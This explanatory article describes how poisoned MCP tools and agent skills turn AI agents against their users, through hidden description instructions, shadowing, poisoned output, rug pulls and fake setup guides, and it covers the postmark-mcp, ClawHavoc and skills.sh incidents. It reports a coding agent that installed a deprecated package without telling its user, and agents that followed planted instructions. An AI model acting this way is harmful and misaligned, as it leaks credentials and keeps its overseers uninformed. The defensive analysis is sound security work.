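# Poisoned tools for AI agents, and two defences: filtering tools by role and operator approval

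## How an AI agent finds and calls tools

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, feeds back the results, and repeats until the task is complete. On its own, a language model only produces text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model lists the steps, and a person has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. Tools let an agent carry out such steps itself. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, and it has a name, a description in ordinary language, a list of the arguments it takes, and code that runs when it is called. The program around the model, called the host, keeps the list of tools and carries out the calls. Claude Code and Visual Studio Code are hosts.

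Anyone can publish a tool, and many of these tools come from people the agent's owner has never met. An agent that receives one takes in its maker's text and often runs their code. The maker can therefore build a poisoned tool, which turns an agent against the people it works for. Two defences have attracted attention. One gives each agent only the tools its role needs, and the other requires a person to approve an agent's tool configuration and every later change to it. Both act on the ordinary process by which agents find and call tools, which a harmless request can illustrate.

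AI agents most commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An MCP server is a program or remote service that offers tools through the protocol. When the MCP project released the current version of its specification in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that can take actions as well as look up information.

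### Publisher, operator and user

The publisher releases a tool, the operator decides which tools an agent gets, and the user gives the agent its tasks. In a company, these roles usually belong to different parties. For example, a software firm publishes a tool for the accounting system, the IT department connects it to an agent, and a bookkeeper types requests.

Surapani and colleagues treat the user and the operator as separate holders of authority because each can limit the other. A user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids, and an operator may connect tools that a particular user has no right to use. The five layers of their scheme are, from top to bottom, the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents and the services that tools reach. The publisher has no layer, which seems right, since nobody delegated anything to it and it has influence only through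 what the tool contains.

On a personal computer, the operator and the user are often the same person. A developer who installs a tool for a coding agent and then gives the agent work acts as both, and no one else reviews the choice of tool.

Operators mostly get tools from registries, which are public sites where publishers post them. Some are general software registries that existed long before agents, such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. Others serve agents specifically. ClawHub, for instance, carries packages for the OpenClaw agent. A listing there, such as *MCP Best Practices*, a reference for people who build MCP servers, includes a one-line install command.

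### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper types "add this invoice to the ledger" and names a file. The operator has already connected the host to two MCP servers, one that reads files in the company's document folder and one that works on the ledger. (The company and its tools are invented, but the messages follow the protocol.)

The host first has to find out which tools it has. For each server it runs a small component, an MCP client, that talks to that server alone. Through it the host sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of what arguments the tool expects. The ledger server's reply might include this:

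```json
{
  "name": "add_entry",
  "description": "Add one entry to the company ledger. Call list_accounts first to find the right account code.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": { "type": "string" },
      "supplier": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "account": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["date", "supplier", "amount", "account"]
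  }
}
```

The host then combines the tools of all connected servers into a single list for the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains. It puts the tools' names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, the text that the model receives before it writes its next output. A host with many servers can fetch definitions as it needs them instead of loading them all at the start. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so if two servers offer a tool named `search`, the host should tell them apart, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each name.

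The context now holds the tool list and the bookkeeper's message. The model writes a call, which is a short structured text containing the tool's name, here `read_file`, and its arguments, here the location of the invoice. The model runs nothing itself. The host parses the text and sends a `tools/call` request to the server that provides the tool. The server's code opens the file and returns its contents, which the host adds to the context.

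Then the loop repeats. The model now has the invoice but no account code. The description of `add_entry` mentions `list_accounts`, so the model calls that next. Its third call is to `add_entry`, with the date, supplier and amount from the invoice and a code from the list. The server writes the row and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the bookkeeper that the invoice is in the ledger.

A call can also fail. If the date is in the wrong format, the server returns an error message, which the host should pass to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. Tool output therefore affects what the agent does next, just as the user's request does.

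The host receives the model's tool call before the server runs it, so the host can stop the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the host show the user the arguments before sending them. Per-call approval is a person's decision on one particular call. The protocol doesn't prescribe how the host should ask for it. Some hosts ask before every call, while others hardly ever ask.

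A server may add or remove tools or change their definitions from one day to the next, and it may return different lists to callers with different permissions. A host can subscribe to notices of these changes, and it can keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests (five minutes, in the protocol's own example). When the copy expires and the host requests the list again, the new definitions replace the old ones in the model's context, unless the host has its own rule for comparing them.

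### The model works from the description

In the invoice example, the model never saw the ledger server's code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from the fact that the code stays on the application's side and the model relies entirely on descriptions to select a tool. The host typically loads those descriptions into the system prompt, the opening part of the context. The publisher's text therefore sits alongside the operator's standing instructions for how the agent should behave.

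Descriptions do more than label tools. The one above contained an instruction about a different tool, to call `list_accounts` first, and the model followed it. That is normal and useful. The Model Context Protocol specification encourages something similar in its advice on tools that keep data between calls. If a server deletes shopping baskets after 24 hours of inactivity, the description of the tool that creates them should mention it, so that the model has the fact available when it decides whether to create one. A publisher who writes a good description is writing guidance for the model, and the model reads it as guidance. (The same habit is what an attacker's hidden instructions exploit.)

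Ye and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a tool's description matters. They took 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, generated new descriptions from the tools' own code, and ran 208 tasks with the original descriptions and with the new ones. The new descriptions raised task success by 4.3% on average. The gain is modest, but the original descriptions were presumably adequate already, and the comparison changed only the text that the model read.

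Ye and colleagues point out that current tool design assumes a tool's description matches its code. Nothing in the `tools/list` exchange checks this. If `add_entry` also sent a copy of every invoice elsewhere, its definition could still look the same.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The ledger server receives only the arguments of calls to its own tools. These principles limit what each server receives, but the model still reads the descriptions and results from every server in a single context.

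### Skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. The folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. The folder may also contain other documents and scripts. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, so agents from different companies can use the same skills.

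The bookkeeper's agent might have a skill on the company's accounting habits, such as which account takes printing costs and what to do with an invoice in a foreign currency. The model receives the skill's contents in stages. When the agent starts, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it reads the whole SKILL.md into its context, and it opens the further documents only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the sizes of the three stages as about 50 tokens, about 500, and 2,000 or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent can have hundreds of skills installed at once.

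The model can, however, run a script without reading it. In Anthropic's example, a skill for handling PDF files includes a program that extracts a form's fields, and the model runs the program without loading its text into the context. A skill can therefore bring in code that the model hasn't read and the operator may not have read either.

Skills are harder to monitor than MCP tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports on a white paper by the security vendor Noma Security, according to which a defender can record the parameters an MCP call sends and the response it gets, but can see only that a skill loaded, not what it did to the model's reasoning afterwards. Suppose the agent books an invoice to the wrong account. The log shows the call to `add_entry` with the wrong code, and that the accounting skill loaded two minutes earlier.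 It can't show whether the mistake came from a sentence in the skill, from the invoice, or from a bad guess by the model.

Noma has products to sell, and the contrast it draws is slightly oversimplified. The agent still acts through tool calls after it has loaded a skill, so its actions remain visible even though their cause is missing. A record of an MCP call is also incomplete, since it covers the request and the reply but not what the server's code did in between.

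### Local and remote servers

How much that gap matters depends on where the code runs. An MCP server can be a local program on the same machine as the host, or a remote service on somebody else's machine that the host reaches over the internet. The tool definitions look the same either way, so the model can't distinguish a local server from a remote one.

With a remote server, the operator can read the tool descriptions and see the replies, but the code that produces them stays with whoever runs the service. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that the service provider can change the descriptions at any time, without any action by the operator. Using a remote server also gives the operator some protection. A remote ledger service receives the arguments the model sends and any access the operator has granted, such as a login to the accounting system, but it cannot directly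 open files on the bookkeeper's computer.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's designers originally had in mind a single application talking to a local server, which is a process on the same machine. Local servers usually arrive as packages from registries such as npm, so the operator has the code and could in principle inspect it. An update normally requires somebody to install a new package, but Help Net Security notes that an operator can configure a server to use the latest version, and the host then fetches any new release each time the agent loads. Skills, by contrast, are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand.

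The drawback of running a server locally is the access it gets. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the host starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams. The operating system normally gives a subprocess the same permissions as the program that started it, and the host has the permissions of the person who opened it. The ledger server needs only one database, but unless somebody has restricted it, it can also read the bookkeeper's other documents, use any passwords or keys stored in that account, and connect to the internet. It can do all this without going through the model, because its code starts to run when the host launches it, before the model has chosen any tool. A prompt asking the user to confirm a tool call doesn't limit what the code does on its own.

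The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends, but does not require, that hosts warn people that servers run with the same privileges as the client, and that they launch servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts off most files and network connections by default. Practice seems to lag behind this guidance. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine. A script in a skill raises the same problem, because it runs with the permissions of whatever process starts it.

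## What makes a tool poisoned

A tool is poisoned if someone has designed its description, code, output or linked content to make an agent work against its user or operator. This can happen even when the agent follows the user's instructions, for example if it uses an email tool that sends each message as requested but also sends a copy to a stranger.

Intent is part of this definition, but it is hard to observe. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *ATLAS*, a poisoned tool passes for a harmless one, but its effects "differ materially from the represented function". An outside investigator can test for this by comparing what the publisher says the tool does with what it does, without knowing who wrote it or why. The comparison doesn't settle every case, because a bug can also make a tool depart from its description.

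Some researchers, including Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, use "tool poisoning" only for malicious instructions in a tool's metadata, such as its description and parameters. They class it as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working. That definition suits their study, which tested how seven MCP hosts handle such metadata, but it would exclude the email tool above, whose description may contain no malicious instructions. The wider definition works better for judging defences, because the user loses the same emails whether or not the description is malicious.

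### Where the poison sits

Suppose the bookkeeper's operator connects a third MCP server, whose `get_rate` tool looks up exchange rates for foreign invoices. If the publisher is an attacker, they can poison the tool in four places.

The model usually receives a tool's description and schema before anything else. The attacker can add a sentence to the description of `get_rate` that directs the agent to read private files and pass their contents as an argument. MITRE counts as part of this layer all static text that explains a tool to the model, including parameter names, help text, examples and the instruction files of skills. Hosts often show people less of this text than they send to the model, so a reviewer may see only part of the malicious instructions, or none. Huang and colleagues report that some hosts show descriptions on a configuration page during setup, but users typically don't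 see them in full while the agent works.

The code behind a tool can do harm even when the tool's text contains nothing malicious. `get_rate` might return the correct rate but also copy the company's invoices to a stranger. The model only has to call the tool for this attack to work, so resisting malicious instructions doesn't help. Deleting the package from its registry doesn't end the attack because, as MITRE points out, installed copies can keep behaving as before.

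The attacker can also poison the output. `get_rate` might return the rate followed by an instruction to send the next payment to a different account. The correct rate makes the reply look normal. Poisoned output can also be a made-up error message, false data or an image. A person who reads the tool's description won't find the instruction there, because the server's code produces the output, and the operator can't inspect the code on a remote server.

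Finally, the tool may contain only a link. Its description might refer the agent to a page of rounding rules on the publisher's website, which the agent reads when it needs them. The publisher can rewrite that page at any time without changing any installed file, so an operator who compares the installed package with the one that passed review will find no difference. Remote content therefore deserves its own place in the list, although MITRE has no separate layer for it. MITRE mentions links as one form that a poisoned response can take, and it may class content that an agent retrieves directly from an attacker's website as a "drive-by compromise".

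MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. It marks poisoned code "Realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, poisoned descriptions "Demonstrated", and poisoned responses only "Feasible". Much of the tool-poisoning research that Huang and colleagues review tests descriptions, which MITRE does not mark as used in real incidents. But the grades depend on which cases people have noticed and reported. A copied email leaves a trace on a mail server, whereas an instruction in a single tool response may leave none unless the host keeps full logs.

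### The attack as a chain

ATLAS breaks an attack into numbered techniques, each with one or more tactics, which are the attacker's purposes at that stage. Four of these techniques, in order, describe an attack through a poisoned tool from publication to harm. MITRE revised all four entries in July 2026 and moved publishing to a new number.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- |
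| The attacker publishes a poisoned tool | AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools (formerly AML.T0104) | Realized |
| The tool enters the victim's system through the supply chain | AML.T0010.005, AI Agent Tool | Realized |
| The victim's agent invokes the tool | AML.T0011.002, Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Realized |
| The agent makes further tool calls that serve the attacker | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |

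Publishing a poisoned tool harms nobody by itself, and ATLAS classifies it under "Resource Development", the tactic of preparing for later operations. The old entry, preserved in MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, mentioned only prompt injection as the content of such a tool. The current entry adds hidden executable behaviour and manipulative responses, and it covers both new tools and altered copies of legitimate ones.

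The supply chain is the set of outside software and services that a system depends on. A poisoned tool enters through it when an operator installs a package or skill, or connects the host to a remote server. MITRE says poisoned tools appeal to attackers because of the access they gain through the agent's other tools. An exchange-rate tool doesn't need the ledger, but it is worth poisoning because it sits in the same context as `add_entry`.

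According to MITRE's current entry on invocation, calling a poisoned tool may expose the agent to poisoned definitions or responses, run harmful code, or cause the agent to call additional tools. The part about definitions is slightly inaccurate, because the model normally has them before it calls any tool. Elsewhere in the same release, MITRE acknowledges that a poisoned tool may influence an agent that never calls it. Harmful code on a local server can also run before the first call. An attack can therefore skip the third step, and a defence that acts only when the agent calls the poisoned tool will be too late to stop such an attack.

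The attacker makes the further calls with the agent's own permissions, and so can use the agent's tools, including any that its user can't operate directly. Tool calls can also send stolen data to the attacker. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an attacker has sensitive information written into the arguments of a seemingly legitimate action, such as an email or an update to a customer record. The tool that sends the data doesn't have to be poisoned. In its February investigations of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) found that tool invocation was a common technique, along with prompt injection and changes to an agent's configuration.

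The July revision added a route that bypasses the tool list. An agent may use a deep link, a web-style address that triggers a particular action in an app, to open an installed application that nobody gave it as a tool. MITRE notes that this may avoid the usual request for confirmation. A filter that controls only the tools on the agent's list would not block this route either.

PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool* describes a January 2026 attack in which a security researcher published a skill containing a hidden instruction for agents running OpenClaw, then named ClawdBot. People installed the skill, and their agents followed the instruction and ran a command that contacted the researcher's server. The researcher used the access only to warn the users.

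### Neighbouring problems

An attacker may poison a tool before its first release or long afterwards. Until July, ATLAS applied technique AML.T0110 only to the later case. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* preserves the older wording, which describes the compromise of benign tools already integrated into an agent's environment. The current entry covers tools poisoned at any time, which seems better because the agent behaves the same way in either case. The timing does affect how much the operator could have known, since a careful review at installation could in principle catch a tool that was already harmful, but not harm that the attacker added six months later.

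An attacker can also poison an honest publisher's tool by breaking into the publisher's source repository or build system and inserting harmful code. In a rug pull, by contrast, the publisher first wins users with a legitimate tool and then pushes a harmful update. ATLAS has a separate entry for rug pulls, AML.T0109.

A benign tool can also deliver an attacker's text. Suppose a supplier hides instructions for the agent in an invoice, and `read_file` returns the invoice unchanged. ATLAS lists the planting of such content as AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. MITRE distinguishes a benign tool that faithfully retrieves malicious data from a malicious or compromised tool that deliberately alters its own result. The model can't tell them apart, because both put hostile text in its context as a tool result. The operator could end an attack by the publisher of `get_rate` by removing that tool.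 Removing `read_file` would only leave the bookkeeper unable to read invoices, and the supplier could try again by email. Reviewing `read_file` wouldn't help either, because there is nothing wrong with the tool. The distinction is less clear when one party controls both the tool and the data. If `get_rate` faithfully returns text from a web page that its own publisher has filled with instructions, the tool is poisoned, because the publisher created that content for the attack.

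A vulnerable tool has a flaw that its publisher didn't intend, such as a failure to check input before running a command. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and others of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The second figure is probably a poor estimate of how many publishers are malicious, because code analysis can flag text that looks like poison but can't establish intent. Honest descriptions can also contain instructions about other tools, as `add_entry` did. A publisher who learns of a vulnerability can fix it with an update, but an attacker's update to a poisoned tool is no more trustworthy than the previous version.

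Ordinary malware may use a tool package only for delivery. For example, the package containing `get_rate` might also steal passwords from the bookkeeper's browser as soon as the host starts the server. The agent's calls to the tool would still return correct rates and do nothing else. MITRE suggests that such software may be better described as a malicious package than as a poisoned tool, because it doesn't subvert the tool's own interface or operation. One test is whether the harm would occur if no agent ever used the tool. This package would steal the passwords anyway, whereas the email tool can copy only messages that somebody sends through it. The distinction affects the defence, because hiding `get_rate` from the model doesn't prevent the password theft if the host still starts the server.

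### Hard cases

Any defence that relies on the judgement of the model, the operator or the user fails if the attack deceives that party. The outcome in each of the following cases therefore depends on which of them the attack deceives.

When harmful code sits behind an honest description, as in the email tool, the description is true but omits the extra copy. The tool is poisoned under the definition above, though not under that of Huang and colleagues. The operator and the user are deceived about where the messages go. The model has the same incomplete information, but it hasn't been tricked into a wrong choice, because the email tool is the right tool for sending an email, so better training wouldn't help. Per-call approval doesn't help either when the extra recipient appears only in the code, since the person sees the arguments that the model wrote. An operator can stop the attack by inspecting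 the code or watching the tool's network traffic before admitting the tool, or by leaving it out of every role that doesn't need email.

A tool's description can cause harm even if the agent never calls the tool. If the description of `get_rate` includes a false rule about how to fill in `add_entry`, the model may follow the rule even when every invoice is in the local currency and it has no reason to call `get_rate`. Security writers call this shadowing, and Invariant Labs, a security firm, demonstrated it in 2025. The tool is poisoned even if its code is harmless and never runs. The attack deceives the model first, and then a user who sees an ordinary-looking call to a trusted ledger tool. Whether it also deceives the operator depends on how much of the description the host displayed at setup. Per-role filtering can stop the attack if the filter keeps the description out of the model's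 context. A filter that only blocks calls to `get_rate` would have no effect, because the attack works without them.

A tool can be clean for fifteen versions and harmful in the sixteenth, as the fake email server postmark-mcp was. The definition of a poisoned tool therefore has to apply to a particular version. Otherwise, version three would count as poisoned even though it contained nothing harmful. An operator who installed that version could correctly judge the code safe and still be mistaken in trusting the publisher. MITRE observes that people tend to scrutinise a component most when they first consider adopting it. A harmful later update, known as a rug pull, exploits that habit. An operator who reviews the sixteenth version and accepts it has been deceived. If the host installs it automatically, the operator never gets to decide. Requiring fresh approval for every change would at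 least restore that decision. A remote server may not show the operator version numbers, so a tool on it can become poisoned within a day without a visible version change.

An analytics tool that discloses its data collection in small print is harder to classify. Suppose its description mentions only usage statistics, its schema requires the text of the user's latest request, and the terms on the publisher's website state that the company stores this text. The model isn't meaningfully deceived, since the schema openly requires the request, but the user, who never saw the terms, may well be. The tool departs materially from its stated function if we judge that function by the description alone, but not if we include the terms. The most workable test is what the operator could reasonably learn. If an operator who reads the description, the schema and the accompanying documents would learn what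 the tool collects, the tool is intrusive but not poisoned, and the user's complaint is partly against the operator who accepted it. If the publisher collects more than those documents disclose, or has buried the disclosure where no reasonable operator would look, the tool is poisoned. Operator approval suits the openly disclosed version well, because the operator can find the problem by reading. A scanner that searches for hidden instructions would probably not detect it.

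Some skills include instructions for the human to run an installer. The ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub used skills that presented malware as a required component. If the agent reads such a skill and tells its user to install the component, the skill is poisoned because it has made the agent pass on the attacker's request, even though the agent performs no harmful action itself. If the request appears only on the registry page, where a person reads it before any agent loads the skill, the case is closer to ordinary malware with a skill as bait. ATLAS has a general technique, User Execution (AML.T0011), for attacks that rely on a person to run something unsafe. Both versions deceive the human, who on a personal computer is usually both operator and user. The model may be deceived too, but this makes little difference because the person runs the installer outside the host. Filtering the agent's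 tools or prompting for approval before each tool call won't detect that step, so the operator's best chance to stop it is before admitting the skill.

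## How poisoned tools are published and installed

A poisoned tool can do harm only after somebody installs it or connects a host to it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a successful attack: users install the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and the tool's code contains the harmful behaviour. A publisher can word the tool's description to make the agent more likely to select it, though selection isn't always necessary because some attacks work without a call.

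Publishing a poisoned tool is easy. In early 2026, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old upload a skill, according to The Hacker News. Getting people to install the tool is harder, and attackers have mostly borrowed their methods from older attacks on software registries. They impersonate a known company, or choose a name one letter away from a popular one. They clone a working project so that the tool works as advertised. Some also keep the tool harmless until it has gained downloads and recommendations, then release a harmful update.

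### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark keeps its own MCP server on GitHub, but says it had not published that server on npm before the incident, so the name was free. Someone else took Postmark's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected, and developers recommended the package to their teams. In version 1.0.16 the publisher added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on a domain he apparently owned. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. Koi, which sells software security products, reported the change in September 2025 and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its scanner had flagged the package because the new version behaved differently from the earlier ones.

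The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying emails.

Koi estimated that the tool was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Nobody measured this. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use, treated the resulting 300 as separate organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

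1,500 × 0.20 × 10 = 3,000

1,500 × 0.20 × 50 = 15,000

Only the download figure in Koi's estimate was measured, and it doesn't show how many organisations use the package. One company's build system can fetch the same package many times a week, and someone who installed it a month ago doesn't appear in this week's count. Some users may also have stayed on a clean version. If 5% of the downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the lower figure would fall to 750. Koi called the estimate a guess, but readers could easily mistake its range for a measurement if it is quoted without the assumptions.

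Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer with a real name and a record of legitimate projects, and wonders what made him turn on his users. Postmark describes an impostor who built trust over 15 versions in order to abuse it. On either account, the publisher would have passed an operator's reputation check. But an operator who checked Postmark's official documentation would have found no npm package listed, even at version 1.0.0, because Postmark didn't have one.

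### ClawHavoc

The attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign published malicious skills without first building a history. In early 2026 Koi audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The Hacker News reports that 335 of these used the same trick, a false "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for, such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro. Other skills posed as betting bots, automatic updaters and connectors for Gmail or Google Drive, and several were named with misspellings of "clawhub". The professional-looking documentation directed Windows users to download an archive containing a program that recorded keystrokes. It directed Mac users to paste a script into the terminal, which led to Atomic Stealer being installed. Criminals can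 rent this password-stealing program for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro, another security company, analysed a variant spread through OpenClaw skills and found that it took stored passwords and files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

Koi also found skills with harmful code inside working functions. Some opened a remote connection for the attacker, and one sent the agent's own credentials to an outside address.

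Look-alike names slow the removal of poisoned tools. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named clawhub, which posed as the official program for managing skills. ClawHub no longer carried it after 3 February, but a variant named clawdhub1 was still available, with nearly 100 installations.

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from a few dozen to more than a thousand. Much of the difference comes from the dates they cover. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counted 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub up to 1 February.

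Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026), a post on a small website, reports that the number of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824 within three weeks as ClawHub grew to more than 10,700 skills. But their share of all skills fell from 12% to about 8%. The post also cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages by March from the Chinese security firm Antiy and calls this roughly one skill in five, but 1,184 is only 11% of 10,700. Antiy may have used a different total or counted packages that ClawHub had already removed. These counts are therefore poor evidence of a trend in how risky a typical skill was.

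Researchers also disagree about what to count. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. Snyk, also a security vendor, reported that 1,467 skills, or 36.82%, had at least one security flaw, including honest mistakes such as a password left in the code. People who checked Snyk's findings confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Snyk's percentages imply a total of just under 4,000 skills, so about 2% of them had a confirmed malicious payload if each payload came from a different skill.

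### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026 an attacker targeted users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools, by combining cloning with a clean start on skills.sh, a skill registry owned by the web company Vercel. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, reconstructs the campaign from the public record.

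On 2 July the attacker registered a look-alike web domain, created a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's, and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. On 5 July the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already had 2,264 installs. The attacker added harmful code to the surrounding project on 6 July but did not change the skills. On 11 July the attacker added the same harmful setup guide in seven places, so the listings that had collected installs as unaltered copies now led to malware. That day the leading skill was eighth on the site's list of trending skills.

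The main files of these skills still described legitimate tasks. An agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version. An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker. Several of the skills referred to one another, so an agent could start with a harmless-looking file and reach the setup guide two steps later.

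A reviewer who read every file in the skill would have found an instruction to download something, but not the stealing program itself, which the attacker could replace at any time. The AIR test skill, a demonstration whose linked content changed after review, used the same gap.

The attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the poisoned skills stayed up for three weeks. Both packages contained the code that did the stealing, which is what package scanners look for, whereas the harmful part of the skills was a few lines of setup instructions. PyPI has also had much longer to attract outside researchers who watch new uploads.

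Zenity found the skills late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the family had more than 1.7 million installs on the skills.sh counters. Vercel counts installs rather than users or victims, so one person who installs a skill on three machines adds three. The total also combines the counters of several skills from the same project, some of which showed nearly 300,000 installs each. If most people installed the whole family at once, the family was installed about 300,000 times, and automated systems could have made many of those installations.

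Even after a skill was installed, the theft through the setup guide required the agent to open the guide and follow it, which it would normally do only if someone wanted Paperclip set up. But the attacker had also built in other triggers, including one that ran during the installation of the copied Paperclip project. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. The headline's claim about victims goes beyond the evidence because, as the article says, the installs are not unique users.

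### How often the first version is clean

A survey by OX Security, which sells software security products, suggests that poisoned tools do not usually start clean, unlike those in the postmark-mcp and skills.sh cases. OX analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

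The 82% is presumably a share of the components that OX flagged, because if it were a share of all components, most open-source software would be malicious. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't specify whether it covers all four groups or only MCP servers. Components may also have been published before OX first observed them. OX's study began in July, so a tool that turned harmful in June would look malicious from the start.

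The survey's figures for hidden instructions have a clearer base. OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, readers can't work out how common hidden instructions are in a whole registry without knowing how many components OX flagged. Its scanner may also have flagged some harmless tools.

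Code that runs during installation or loading appeared in 16% of flagged MCP servers. None of the flagged skills contained such code, but 44% of them contained instructions to send data out. A registry that checks skills only for suspicious code will therefore miss much of what OX found in them.

If the 82% figure is roughly right, comparing a new version with an old one would catch postmark-mcp but miss most poisoned tools, which an operator would have to recognise at the first installation. However, the figure counts components rather than the people they affected. A tool with a clean history has had time to gain users, so one harmful update to it may affect more people than dozens of malicious skills with few or no downloads.

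### When the operator doesn't choose the code

In all these methods, a person finds a tool and decides to install it, but increasingly a coding agent makes the choice. A developer types "set up a GitHub MCP" and the agent picks a package. Glow Labs studied sessions in which agents installed or suggested outdated MCP servers, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In one, the agent looked up the package, saw a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

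Those servers were abandoned, not poisoned, and Glow Labs looked only at sessions where the problem occurred, so the 98% isn't a rate for installations in general. But an agent that ignores a plain warning from the registry probably won't notice a slightly wrong publisher name either. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes research in which a test package recorded the programs that had started its installation, which included coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research. One of the researchers said that agents treat vendors' documentation as ground truth. The skills.sh attacker exploited the same trust with a false setup guide.

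An operator who picks a server carefully may still not know what code it will run later. Most software relies on other packages, called dependencies, and some launchers download fresh copies of them. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server at the security company Corelight that was set to run one fixed release. The launcher fixed the server's version but not the versions of its dependencies. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, although nobody had changed the configuration.

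Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation method for 23 of them fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch or at every new installation or build. An attacker who takes over one of those dependencies doesn't need to publish an MCP server or persuade anyone to install it. A hijacked release may be available for only a few hours, but Corelight's launcher built a new environment about every two days, so it regularly had a chance to download one.

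### Can registries screen poisoned tools out?

A registry handles every tool before any operator does, so it is the obvious place to stop a poisoned one, but many registries have made little effort to do so. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it without review and only GitHub's registry blocked it, which leaves one marketplace unexplained. The test server contained no real malware, according to *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026), an April article in the Russian security magazine Хакер. A good scanner might therefore have had little to detect, but the nine marketplaces should still have reviewed the server.

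After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw's creator added a reporting feature to ClawHub. Signed-in users can flag a skill, and ClawHub hides it by default once more than three users have flagged it. The feature depends on users noticing the harm, and postmark-mcp's users would not have seen the extra copy when sending email normally. Four accounts acting together could also hide a harmless skill.

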